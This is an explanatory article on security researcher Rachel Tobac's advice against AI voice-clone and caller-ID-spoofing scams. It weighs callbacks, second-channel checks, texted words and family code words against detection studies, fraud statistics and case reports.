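# Rachel Tobac's advice on AI impersonation: second channels, callbacks and code words

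## What does Rachel Tobac recommend, and what attack is it meant to stop?

Rachel Tobac is an American ethical hacker. Organisations pay her to break into them and then help them keep other attackers out. She specialises in social engineering, which means getting information, money or access by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. She runs SocialProof Security, which she and her husband founded in 2017 to test and train organisations against such deception. Much of her public advice concerns impersonation, including phone calls in which software imitates a voice the listener knows. She says people should contact the supposed caller another way to check whether the request is real before doing anything sensitive.

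Tobac had no technical background when she started this work, and she said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that she had never written a line of code. She studied neuroscience and behavioural analysis, worked in special education and performed improv comedy. In an interview for New America's *A Human to Know* (2017), she compared her phone technique to training a laboratory rat, because she uses a warm tone when the other person gives her something useful and doesn't react when they don't. She got her break at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. She finished second three years in a row in a contest there, in which competitors sit in a soundproof glass booth and persuade real companies to give up information while an audience listens.

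The attack Tobac warns about involves two tools, voice cloning and caller ID spoofing. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person. The software works from a recording of that person and speaks whatever words its user supplies. Older synthetic voices required an actor to spend hours in a recording booth, but a clone can need as little as ten seconds of speech, according to AIP Publishing. Caller ID spoofing makes a call display a name or number that is not the caller's own. In a 2020 AARP podcast episode, *Rachel Tobac Hacks 'The Perfect Scam'*, she explained that if she spoofs the number of a best friend saved in someone's contacts, that person's phone will show the friend's name. This doesn't always work, and when she tried it on the host, one phone blocked her and another flagged a later call as a spam risk. Spoofing also doesn't give the caller control of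 the real line, so anyone who calls the displayed number reaches its true owner.

### The 60 Minutes demonstration

In 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* hired Tobac to show what the two tools can do together. She chose to impersonate the correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi, whose voice anyone can find in years of broadcasts, and to call Alfonsi's colleague Elizabeth. Elizabeth had agreed to take part in a hack, but she did not know when or how it would happen, or whom Tobac would impersonate.

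On the morning of filming, Tobac called Elizabeth from a hallway, and Elizabeth's phone showed Alfonsi's name. Using a clone of Alfonsi's voice, Tobac apologised and said she needed "my passport number because the Ukraine trip is on". After a silence, Elizabeth found the number and read it out. She thought she was giving Alfonsi her own passport number, which helps explain why the request seemed harmless.

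Tobac later wrote that the hack took five minutes in total, but that figure leaves out the preparation. She said on Darknet Diaries that she had also researched phone numbers and upcoming travel, and had adjusted the voice clone, made from about five minutes of recorded speech, until it was passable.

Elizabeth was silent before she answered because the cloned voice sounded strange to her, and she was looking at her phone's screen to make sure the call really came from Alfonsi. But Tobac controlled both the voice and the caller ID, so checking one against the other couldn't reveal the impersonation.

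One staged call isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed. It also isn't clear whether the staging made this one more or less likely to work. Elizabeth had been warned that something was coming, which should have made her warier than most people, but she was also busy on a film set at seven in the morning, and the request was routine.

### The advice, and its age

Tobac published her advice with the story, in a Twitter thread as RachelTobac (2023). She starts by asking people to tell family and colleagues that caller ID is easy to fake and that voices now are too. She therefore advises anyone who gets an alarming call from a person they know to confirm it through another method of communication, such as a text, a direct message or a separate call, before sending money or data. If the person doesn't answer, she suggests messaging them repeatedly on several services and getting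 others to do the same.

Tobac observed that victims often do contact the person being impersonated, but only after wiring the money, and then learn that the person was safe all along. She recommends making that check a few minutes earlier, before sending the money.

She also gave a warning sign that doesn't depend on sound. Scammers rely on urgency and fear, so a message whose premise is "too dire (or too good to be true)" is probably a scam. She said secret code words would suit some people and not others, and that in general she preferred to keep the advice simple. A near-identical version on the social network Mastodon, posted by racheltobac as *Here's how I used AI to clone a 60 Minutes correspondent's voice*, also describes the second check as "kind of like human MFA". MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires more than one kind of proof to log in, such as a password plus a code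 from a phone.

Tobac calls this habit being "politely paranoid", a phrase she was using before people applied it to AI impersonation. She used it on the AARP podcast in 2020, when the threats under discussion were fake airline emails and bogus COVID-19 websites. She said that if a company called her, she would call it back, and that she would use two methods of communication to confirm that people were who they claimed to be. She had done so with the podcast's host that morning. "Politely paranoid" was also the theme of an interview with her that the security company Sophos published that December. She had described similar behaviour in the 2017 New America interview, where she said that if a caller claimed to be from a conference she was attending and wanted her to click a link to confirm her badge number, she would hang up. She admitted that this sometimes meant hanging up on legitimate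 callers.

Voice cloning therefore changed little in her advice beyond its first line, which now tells people to distrust voices as well as caller ID. The rule depends on what the caller requests. In *How Rachel Tobac Hacked Me*, a 2024 episode of the podcast 8th Layer Insights, she applied it to a finance employee whose chief financial officer calls to ask for a wire transfer to a new account. She argued that telling such employees never to click or respond is useless because responding is their job, but they can message the CFO through a different channel from the one used for the request. She estimated, as a practitioner and not from measured data, that this would catch her and real criminals about nine times out of ten.

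### Why not just listen harder?

Tobac's thread gives no tips for recognizing a fake voice by ear, such as listening for robotic intonation or missing breaths, although such tips are an obvious thing to offer a worried public. A fair amount of experimental work now bears on whether they would help.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes two tasks that listeners face: deciding whose voice they are hearing and deciding whether a human produced it. The best test of both is Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and recruited 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener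 said "same person" about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was only 11%, so listeners weren't just saying yes to every pair.

The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would score 50%. That accuracy would help little on the phone. Suppose someone thinks a distressed caller is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, then listens and decides that the voice sounds real. At these rates, listeners judge 67.4% of real voices and 39.2% of clones to be real, so the chance that the caller is a clone drops from 50% to 0.392 / (0.392 + 0.674), or roughly 37%.

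Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a bleaker result from a smaller experiment. Fifty listeners heard 40 human voices and a clone of each, and labelled the clones human 58% of the time and the real people 62%. The usual measure of discrimination, d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of clones they call human, and z converts each share into a distance along the normal curve. A d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell the two apart. These listeners averaged 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate group scored 1.30 with generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones, so listeners lacked some cues they might have used.

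The largest and most recent study, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost as many as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems, the kind a scammer can most easily rent. The share of genuine recordings that players recognised as genuine fell from 72.7% in 2021 to 64.1% in 2026. The players chose to take part, and the game presented difficult fakes more often than easy ones, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. But the drop on real voices suggests that telling people to be suspicious of what they hear will lead some of them to disbelieve a relative who really is in trouble. A message to the relative's own phone can correct that mistake as well as the mistake of believing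 a fake.

Practice raised the accuracy of Müller and Choong's players by about four percentage points, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, and they stopped improving at around twenty rounds. They also got immediate feedback on every answer, while scam victims get none until it is too late. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake speech but did not improve their judgments.

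Feeling confident isn't a reliable guide either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played people the opening lines of scam calls, read by AI voices and by human speakers. Listeners got 37.5% right, which is worse than chance, and were often fairly sure of their wrong answers. The study had only 22 participants and 16 clips, so the figure means little, and the AI voices were generic. In a preregistered experiment, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people performed significantly above chance. Results differ on whether people are somewhat good at this or hopeless, but a voice isn't safe to act on in either case.

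One objection is that people may judge a voice they know well better than Barrington's listeners judged strangers' voices. That seems plausible, and these experiments don't settle it. Elizabeth's case is a little discouraging, though, because she knew Alfonsi's voice, heard that something was off, and gave up the number anyway. Barrington and colleagues raise another objection. Their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips, so they suggested that a suspicious person might keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 listeners had similar results but didn't confirm the idea. The tactic also keeps a frightened person on the line with someone skilled at persuasion.

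### How common is it?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports from the American public, counted scams involving AI for the first time in its report on 2025. It logged 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, and 4% of the total losses, given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

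The attack in Tobac's thread, an AI clone of a relative in an emergency, is a type of "distress scam." SecureWorld reports that these scams accounted for just over $5 million in 2025, well under 1% of the AI-linked total. The FBI recorded much larger losses from people posing as government officials ($797.9 million) and from business email compromise ($3 billion), in which a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. In the consumer complaints that the Federal Trade Commission gathers separately, the biggest losses came from investment scams, at $7.9 billion according to AARP.

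The AI numbers are probably too low. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that they cover complaints that contained references to AI, so they depend on victims realising that AI was involved. The listening experiments suggest that many would not, though some victims presumably make the reverse mistake and blame a clone when the caller was a good actor. Most fraud also goes unreported. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But the group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for online crime as a whole are both about seven times the FBI's, so the AI figure looks like a general allowance for underreporting rather than separate evidence about AI.

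Present figures for family emergency calls suggest that voice cloning plays a minor part in them. In the 2024 interview, Tobac said that phone scams don't necessarily need AI. She said attackers often don't know whom to imitate, so they play a generic voice that could pass for a nephew or an aunt, with a story about a car crash. At that time she could point to only one really good example in the news of a large corporate theft by deepfake, meaning AI-made audio or video of a real person. A company in Hong Kong had lost $25 million after a faked video call. She also cited a woman who put $50,000 in cash into a shoebox and handed it to a stranger because authoritative-sounding callers had told her she was linked to a financial crime. Listening for signs of a synthetic voice would not have helped her if the callers were human, but hanging up and contacting the real agency would have worked whether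 they were human or AI.

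## How does checking through a second channel work, and when does it fail?

When a request arrives through one channel, such as a phone call, the recipient checks that it is real before acting on it by contacting the supposed sender through a second channel of the recipient's choosing. An impostor can pass this check only by controlling both channels, and a cloned voice with a spoofed caller ID gives them control of only the first.

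### A nephew who needs bail

Tobac described the family version in *Fireside Chat and Live Hacking Demo*, hosted by 1Kosmos, which sells identity verification. A caller posing as a nephew says he has hit a pregnant woman with his car and needs $10,000 in cash for bail. She called this one of the most common scams involving cloned voices, though criminals were using the story before clones were easy to make. In CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents* (2023), Susan Monahan, an 81-year-old tax preparer, described hearing it in June 2020 from a caller she took for her grandson Brandon. When she told him he didn't sound like Brandon, he said he had a cold. He begged her not to call his parents. A supposed lawyer then kept her on the phone while she rushed to the bank for $9,000, which a courier collected at her door.

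To check the nephew's story, an aunt hangs up without promising anything and contacts him another way. Tobac suggested texting him, messaging him on Instagram or wherever they normally chat, or calling the number already in the aunt's contacts. The aunt pays nothing until she hears back. Tobac said that nine times out of ten, "probably 9.9", the nephew turns out to be at the gym and replies that he is fine. That is her guess at how often the emergency is invented, not at how often the check works.

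Tobac recommends the callback, which means ringing the person back. On *How to Protect Yourself from Scammers*, a 2024 WNYC radio discussion, she advised calling the nephew back "to thwart spoofing", which she said takes under 30 seconds with an app that costs less than a dollar. Spoofing doesn't take over the real phone line, so the aunt's call goes to her nephew's own phone. Elizabeth would likewise have reached the real Alfonsi by ringing her back.

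Other organisations give the same advice. Singh, writing for the security training organisation SANS, tells people to hang up and call back on a trusted number, perhaps by video. The Los Angeles County consumer affairs department (LA County DCBA, 2023) says to use a number the person already knows is their relative's. That condition matters if the caller claims to be on a borrowed or new phone, because tapping "call back" in the call log would then reconnect the aunt to the impostor.

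### A CFO who wants a wire

At work, the request is more likely to sound routine, like the CFO's call to a finance employee about a wire transfer to a new account. For that case, Tobac suggested on 8th Layer Insights that the employee check through Slack (a workplace chat service), Signal (an encrypted messaging app) or email. *Hacker-Tested, Security-Leader Approved*, an article Tobac wrote with a security executive, Gabay, adds the callback, in which the employee hangs up and rings the number on file. She can get that number from the company directory. Before hanging up, she can truthfully tell the caller that she will start on the request now.

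Many people find it harder to question a boss than a relative, and Tobac offers wording that avoids an accusation. Optery, a company that removes personal data from the web, quotes her advice on urgent emails in its *Privacy Protectors Spotlight* profile of her. She suggests contacting the sender another way with a "quick question about that email". A real CFO can answer that in seconds. Employees may well skip the check if they have to ask "are you really you?"

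The reply confirms only who made the request. Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier has already persuaded the real CFO that the supplier has changed banks. The CFO will then confirm the wire in good faith, and the money will still go to the criminal. The employee must therefore also call the supplier, on a number the company had before the reported change. Tobac and Gabay list a vendor's request to update payment details among the routine-looking requests that attackers exploit, and they want staff to confirm such changes through a second channel before making them.

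### Why a video call didn't save Arup

The Hong Kong theft that Tobac has cited as her main example of deepfake fraud hit Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. Lancaster University's *Bot or Not?*, a podcast episode that invents a name and thoughts for the employee involved, says the theft began with an email that seemed to come from the CFO in London and asked for a discreet task. The employee had doubts. The sender then scheduled a video conference, where the employee saw what appeared to be the CFO and several other senior colleagues.

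The worker had suspected phishing but dropped the suspicion because the people on the call, all of them fakes, looked and sounded like colleagues, according to the *Fortune* article *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). The impostors ordered 15 transfers to five local accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), and continued to give instructions afterwards by email, instant message and one-to-one video call.

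By then the employee had dealt with the "CFO" in several media, and everything agreed. But the attackers had arranged the video call, and they would have made it agree with the email whether or not the employee was suspicious, so the agreement was no evidence that the CFO was real. Someone who took Tobac's short formula, to use two methods of communication, too literally could have counted that call as the second method. A video call would have been a good check if the employee had started it, using the CFO's contact details from the company directory.

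The employee uncovered the fraud by emailing London headquarters. The attackers had also made first contact by email, but this time the employee chose the address. Switching to a different medium is still worthwhile, because criminals who have broken into an executive's real mailbox can read and answer a query sent there, while a phone call to the executive bypasses them.

### The texted word

Tobac described a quicker variant to *WIRED* in December 2024, for use while the caller is still on the line. The aunt thinks of a word, texts it to the number she already has for her nephew, and asks the caller to read it out. A caller holding the nephew's phone can do so at once, but an impostor who has only spoofed the number can't, because the text goes to the real phone. The aunt and nephew don't need to agree on a code word beforehand, and each word is new, so researching the family doesn't help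 a criminal.

The aunt has to send the word to the known number. If the caller sends her a code and she reads it back, she shows only that she has her own phone, and she may give the caller access to one of her accounts. This happened to a listener who called in to the WNYC programme after ringing what he thought was PayPal and reading out a code he had received. Tobac explained that it was probably the login code for his own account, which the thieves had triggered by entering his password.

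A determined attacker might use the same trick to beat the texted word. An accomplice could ring the nephew, pose as his phone company and ask him to read out the word he has just received. The attacker would have to deceive two people at once, which seems a lot of work for a bail scam. A more ordinary problem is that a genuine nephew calling from a police station doesn't have his phone and will fail the test. A wrong answer, or none, doesn't prove that the caller is a criminal, but it is a reason to keep checking before paying.

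### When the second channel fails

An attacker can sometimes take over a phone number. In a SIM swap, the criminal persuades the phone company to move someone's number to a SIM card the criminal holds, and then receives that person's calls and texts. On 8th Layer Insights, Tobac gives the example of a caller who claims to have dropped a phone in the toilet and to need a new SIM. Daily Security Review's *Scattered Spider*, about a loose collective of criminals who specialise in impersonation, warns that a SIM swap can defeat a callback. A SIM swap would also defeat the texted word.

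Tobac recommends protecting important accounts with an email address that has a long, unique password and MFA, because people never fully control their phone numbers. For the same reason, a large payment is safer to confirm through a channel that doesn't depend on a phone number. Attackers need a separate SIM swap for each person they impersonate, so the method suits a planned attack on an executive better than random calls to relatives.

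Messaging accounts fail in a similar way. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes criminals who break into someone's Facebook or Instagram account, often through an unsafe app that the owner has allowed to connect to it. They clone the owner's voice from videos on the account and use it to call a relative. If the relative calls back through the hacked account, the criminals answer in the same voice. Trend Micro sells security software and gives no count of such cases. Still, a familiar account shouldn't be assumed to be an independent channel, because one break-in can give criminals both the voice samples and control of the callback. An ordinary phone call to the owner, or a message to someone who is with them, would get around the scheme.

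Giving the victim a number to call takes far less skill. Two of the people CBS News interviewed lost money this way. Steve Savage lost $14,000 after calling the "customer service" number in a fake email about a subscription, and Ester Maestre lost $11,300 after an alarm on her iPad told her to call tech support. Placing the call themselves may have felt like taking control. The caller to WNYC had looked up PayPal's number himself, but he trusted a search result. Tobac warned that criminals buy the ads at the top of Google's results.

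People should take the callback number from a source the caller can't influence, such as the back of a bank card or the contact page of a website they already know. Krebs on Security (2020), a blog on computer crime, called hanging up and calling back the golden rule for calls from a bank. It described a customer, Mitch, who followed only half of the rule and had to rely on his bank to reverse an unauthorised wire transfer. According to Total Defense, a security company, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also tells people to use a contact method they already know and to ignore any number in the suspicious message.

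### When nobody answers, or the caller won't let go

Sometimes a callback goes to the right number but the relative doesn't answer. This is weak evidence either way, because people miss calls for ordinary reasons as well as in emergencies. FOX 5 NY's *I swear it was her cry* describes a woman named Stephanie who heard crying on a call and believed it was her kidnapped sister. On Find My iPhone, her sister's phone appeared to be at her sister's apartment. This independent evidence was correct, but Stephanie couldn't bring herself to rely on it and made a payment. When the call cut out, she and a cousin called her sister from another phone and got no answer. They then reached the doorman of her sister's building, who found her sister asleep.

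LA County DCBA suggests trying other relatives or friends when the person can't be reached. A workplace can also help. In a Montana case reported by Moneywise, police told a mother to contact her daughter's workplace, which confirmed that the daughter was safe there, and the mother paid nothing. If a nephew is said to be in jail, he may not be able to answer his phone, but his aunt can find the jail's number herself and call to check.

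Kidnapping callers try to prevent all of this by forbidding the victim to hang up or speak to anyone. SANS tells people to hang up, but Techwalla's *AI Kidnapping Scam Explained* passes on guidance from the FBI's El Paso office to stay on the line and stall while someone else calls or texts the relative from another phone. The victim can say, for instance, that writing down the demands will take a few minutes. If the caller claims to be a bank or a CFO, hanging up is better because it does no harm and stops the persuasion. But a mother who believes that a kidnapper will hurt her child if she hangs up probably won't do it, so she needs a check that works during the call.

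In some cases, bystanders have used the second channel. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that a mother named DeStefano was at a dance studio when a caller claimed to have her daughter and demanded $1 million, later $50,000. She kept him talking while one mother called 911 and another called her husband. Within four minutes they knew that her daughter was safe. In the Montana case, the mother's sister secretly dialled 911. Someone who is alone can still use the texted word, because they can text while talking.

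The demand for isolation is a warning sign. *Deepfakes and Vishing*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, lists secrecy and resistance to identity checks among the signs of fraud. On WNYC, a woman described a call from supposed customs officers who told her to verify their badge numbers online. They hung up when she offered instead to drive to a police station and continue the call with an officer in the room.

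### Skipped checks and beaten checks

Some of these failures require real work from the attacker, but in the cases above the costliest mistake was usually checking only after the money was gone, a mistake Tobac described in her 2023 thread. Stephanie paid before she reached the doorman, and the Arup employee wrote to London after making the transfers. Arshad reports another case from May 2026, in which Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, heard what she thought was her 37-year-old daughter's voice. She followed a supposed cartel member's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. Only when she couldn't find her daughter at the agreed meeting place did she call her and learn that she had been at work the whole time.

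A small calculation, with invented numbers, separates the two ways to lose. Let s be the probability that the target skips the check, and q the probability that the attacker controls the second channel when the target does check. The fraud gets past the check if the target skips it, or if the target makes it and the attacker answers, so its probability of passing is

s + (1 − s)q.

Suppose people skip the check 30% of the time and attackers control the second channel 2% of the time. The probability that the protection fails is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.314. Making the second channel impossible to hijack would only lower that to 0.30, while halving the skipped checks would lower it to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.167. If people still skipped 30% of checks, hijacked channels would cause more failures than skipped checks only if attackers controlled the second channel more than about 43% of the time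 (0.3/0.7). That might be true for an executive whose phone number and mailbox a criminal has already taken over, but it is hard to believe for most families.

The formula leaves out relatives who don't answer. It also treats s as fixed, although callers try to raise it by rushing and frightening people. For most people, then, a simple check they will remember in a panic is better than a stronger one they might skip, which supports Tobac's preference for plain advice.

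Tobac's unmeasured estimate is that second-channel checks catch attackers "9 times out of 10". On 8th Layer Insights she said this applies if the employee actually verifies, so it is closer to a claim about q than about the overall result, and it would put q at about 0.1 in the same formula. With s still at 0.3, the fraud would pass 37% of the time, and skipped checks would account for roughly four-fifths of the losses. She also told CBS News that when she makes the kind of call she made to Elizabeth, the person falls for it "every single time". Taken at face value, that means almost nobody she calls makes the check unprompted.

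## Are code words worth having?

A code word is a secret word or phrase that people agree on in advance to prove their identity later. A voice clone copies how a person sounds but not what they know, so a criminal who hasn't learned the word can't make the clone say it. Someone who gets an alarming call can ask for the word instead of relying on the voice. This also works against a human mimic.

Tobac treats code words as an optional extra, less important than the second-channel check. In the 2023 thread she posted as RachelTobac, she wrote that a verification word "won't work for all people but could work for some", and that those it suits should use it. In December 2024 she told *WIRED* that someone in a real accident may not remember the word, and that families give theirs away in public posts.

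Other advisers put the code word first. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public notice of 3 December 2024, lists seven tips, and the first is to create a secret word or phrase with one's family. Hanging up and calling back is fifth, and that tip is written for calls from a bank or other organisation. A family that forgot its word would have only one other tip for telling a relative from a clone on the phone, which is to listen closely to tone and word choice. The listening experiments give little reason to rely on that. The FBI's list may not be in order of importance, but the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* explicitly calls a safe word "an excellent first line of defense" and puts the callback among the extra steps.

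### From the school gate to the FBI

Parents used code words long before voice cloning existed. Eden (2026), in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, recalls being told as a schoolboy never to accept a lift from a stranger who didn't know the family password. He still remembers it decades later. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor says her family chose a word to prevent anyone from kidnapping her from the car line at elementary school. They now keep it mostly to protect her parents from impostors.

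Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there’s a simple defense* traces the use of code words against AI impersonation to Asara Near, a developer who proposed a "proof of humanity" word on Twitter on 27 March 2023. Contacts could ask for it after a strange and urgent call. Someone may well have suggested the idea earlier, and Tobac already treated it as other people's advice in a thread that year. The British bank Starling began promoting "safe phrases" in September 2024 (CNN, 2024), and the FBI's notice followed in December.

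The advice has since spread well beyond Britain and America. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) cites Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, Hong Kong's investor education council and the police in Shizuoka, Japan. The Shizuoka police recommend a code word to guard against "ore-ore" fraud, in which callers pose as a son or grandchild. In August 2026, Germain wrote for the BBC in *The secret codewords that scammers hate* that experts agree a codeword is the easiest protection.

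### Choosing a word and keeping it

A good code word is easy to recall in a panic and hard for a stranger to find out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suggests a family joke or the name of a familiar object. The National Cybersecurity Alliance rules out birthdays and pet names. In CBS News' *AI voice scams are on the rise. Here's how to protect yourself*, security executive James Scobey also warns against street names and towns, and says a phrase of at least four words is safer. In *‘Coffee with mayo and onions’*, the Dutch bank ABN AMRO offers the title phrase as an example, which is memorable but unsafe to use now that the bank has published it.

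Length probably matters less for a code word than for a computer password. A program can try millions of passwords, while a caller gets one or two guesses before the listener becomes suspicious. A word that someone can look up is a bigger danger than a short one.

A question can replace a code word. In The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?*, the security executive Dan Woods gives the example "What did you do with the wand?" When his daughter was five, she used to pretend to turn him into a puppy with a wand. Such a question helps the person remember the answer, which simply asking for a password doesn't. This answer has been published in a newspaper, so Tobac's worry about public posts applies to it, though Woods presumably kept his family's real phrase private.

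Families should share the word in person, and Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* adds that anyone who must write it down should use paper and never save it digitally. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, however, allows storing it in an encrypted password manager. EFF also favours paper for people with weaker memories, since a phone scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find the note. That seems right, but a note by the phone helps only the person at home who asks for the word, not a grandson who has to remember it when he calls from a hospital.

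That makes rehearsal important. Hany Farid, who worked on the Barrington listening experiments, has a code word with his wife. He told Scientific American that couples should quiz each other now and then, because they rarely use the word and easily forget it. They also need to agree on when to ask for it. One expert told Germain that a call about picking up milk doesn't warrant the password, but a call about an accident and a money transfer does.

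### What a forgotten word means

Tobac's objection is plausible. Even EFF, which recommends having a family code word, warns that people forget basic things in a panic or after a trauma. But nobody seems to have tested how many people can remember their code word in a real emergency.

An example with invented numbers shows how much forgetting would matter. Suppose families with code words receive 100 emergency calls, 90 from scammers and 10 from real relatives. None of the scammers knows the word, and 4 of the relatives forget it.

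| | Gives the word | Fails to give it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine callers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Scammers | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Of the 94 callers who fail, 4 are real relatives, so a failed word raises the chance of a scam from 90% to about 96%. That is a good reason not to send money yet, but a family that treated failure as proof of a scam would abandon 4 of the 10 relatives who needed help.

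ABN AMRO makes this mistake when it tells people that a caller who doesn't know the password is a scammer and that they can end the call. Starling Bank gives better advice, telling people to end the call, pay nothing and contact the person on another platform. This is a second-channel check, so Starling and Tobac disagree less than their headline advice suggests.

A leak causes a different error. If 3 of the 90 scammers have learned the word, a third of the nine callers who give it correctly are scammers. Even a few leaks can make a correct answer unreliable when scams greatly outnumber real emergencies, so a large payment is worth a second check even after the caller gives the right word.

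### How a word gets out

Families can accidentally reveal a code word while choosing it. When an editor at Scientific American proposed a question and answer to her family, a relative immediately gave the answer in a group text, and they had to find another. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises changing the word if anyone posts even an accidental hint online.

Using a code word also exposes it, because anyone who overhears a fixed word can repeat it on a later call, as *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* points out. Starling Bank advises changing the phrase occasionally, and immediately if it may no longer be private. After each change, people may forget the new phrase.

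A criminal may also get the word by asking for it. Eva Velasquez, who runs the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, gave CBS News the example of a fake grandchild who claims to be in jail and too distraught to remember the password. A grandparent eager to help may then supply it. Velasquez said her organisation had seen "a couple incidents" in which the victim said the word first. The check therefore works only if the person asking for money says the word without hints from the listener.

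The fake grandchild's excuse for not knowing the code word is hard to dismiss because a real grandchild who had forgotten it would say the same thing. The grandparent can't settle the question from the caller's explanation and has to contact the grandchild or someone who knows where the grandchild is.

People also have to remember to ask for the code word. Jennifer DeStefano, the mother who got the kidnapping call at the dance studio, wrote in her Senate testimony that people have probably never stopped a despairing relative to check their identity, according to Scientific American. CNN reported that in a survey of more than 3,000 adults for Starling's campaign, 8% said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for even if the call seemed strange. A code word won't help them unless agreeing on one gets them to ask for it.

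Code words can also be less useful in kidnapping calls, because the caller can refuse to let the victim speak. Germain tells the story of Elizabeth Benz, a mother in Buffalo, New York, who got a call in September 2025 and heard what she took to be her 16-year-old son John sobbing. A stranger then took the phone and threatened to kill John unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart parking lot. Benz could have demanded that John say a code word, but a real kidnapper might also have refused to put him back on, so she would have learned little from a refusal. The BBC article recommends code words, but this scam ended through a second channel, when John's brother got hold of him at a football game.

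### What the word adds to a callback

In the 100-call example, a family that uses a second channel to check every caller who fails the code word still has to check 94 callers. If the family would otherwise have checked all 100, the word saves only 6 checks, which looks like a small convenience for a lot of preparation. This seems a better argument for Tobac's ranking than either of the two she gave *WIRED*.

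A code word also protects only families that have arranged one, and most haven't. In CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), a survey of 1,988 people, 74% agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, but 20% had done so. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain and German-speaking countries and found that only 18% had created a family code word, although 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness.

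Canadians may do somewhat better. A poll for the bank RBC put the share at 27%, according to Insurance Business' *Canadians brace for ‘impossible to detect’ scams as AI raises fraud fears*. In a survey by the payments company Interac, 13% had never heard of the practice. ABN AMRO surveyed more than 1,000 Dutch people who help someone else with online banking, and found that 1 in 6 had agreed on a password with that person and half planned to. These are self-reports collected by companies with banking or security services to promote. People who have chosen a word may also forget it or fail to ask for it, whereas anyone can try a callback without preparing.

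A code word works in some cases that a callback handles badly. A nephew calling from a police station on a borrowed phone can't answer his own phone or read out a word his aunt texts to it, but he can say a code word he remembers. A criminal who has taken over his number through a SIM swap can answer her callback and still not know the word. The aunt can also ask for the word without hanging up. EFF adds that asking for it gives a frightened person a minute to think about whether the story makes sense.

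Agreeing on a code word also gets relatives talking about these scams, which 67% of CommBank's respondents had not done. That conversation may be as useful as the code word, though no one has measured the benefit of either.

A family willing to rehearse should probably have a code word, as long as everyone knows what to do when it fails. Velasquez's advice in The Spokesman-Review was to "go to the source", meaning the relative or someone close to them. In the May 2026 CNN article *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*, Duffy likewise recommends contacting the person by other means and adds the code word as a precaution, which is roughly the order of priority Tobac gives them.

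### Codes that change every 30 seconds

An authenticator app offers a way round leaks and reuse. These apps generate the six-digit codes that people type when logging in to websites, and relatives can use the same method to check each other. Eden proposes that the whole family scan one QR code, which puts the same secret key on every phone. Each app then computes

code = f(K, ⌊t/30⌋),

where K is the key, t is the time in seconds and ⌊t/30⌋ counts the 30-second intervals that have passed. Every phone shows the same digits until the next interval begins. The function f is hard to reverse, so someone who overhears a code can't work out the key or predict the next code.

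When a supposed relative calls, the listener asks for the first three digits of a six-digit code, and the caller then asks for the last three. Both sides have to prove who they are because a scammer could reply "correct" to any number. Splitting the code raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in a million to one in a thousand, a risk Eden accepts.

Eden lists several gaps in the scheme. A thief with an unlocked phone can read out the right digits, and so can a relative acting under threat. A criminal connected to both people can pass each one's digits to the other. If the whole family shares one key, a brother can also pose as his sister. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Pairwise Authentication of Humans*, describes a version that avoids this last problem by giving each pair of people its own key. He called the design "simple, and clever".

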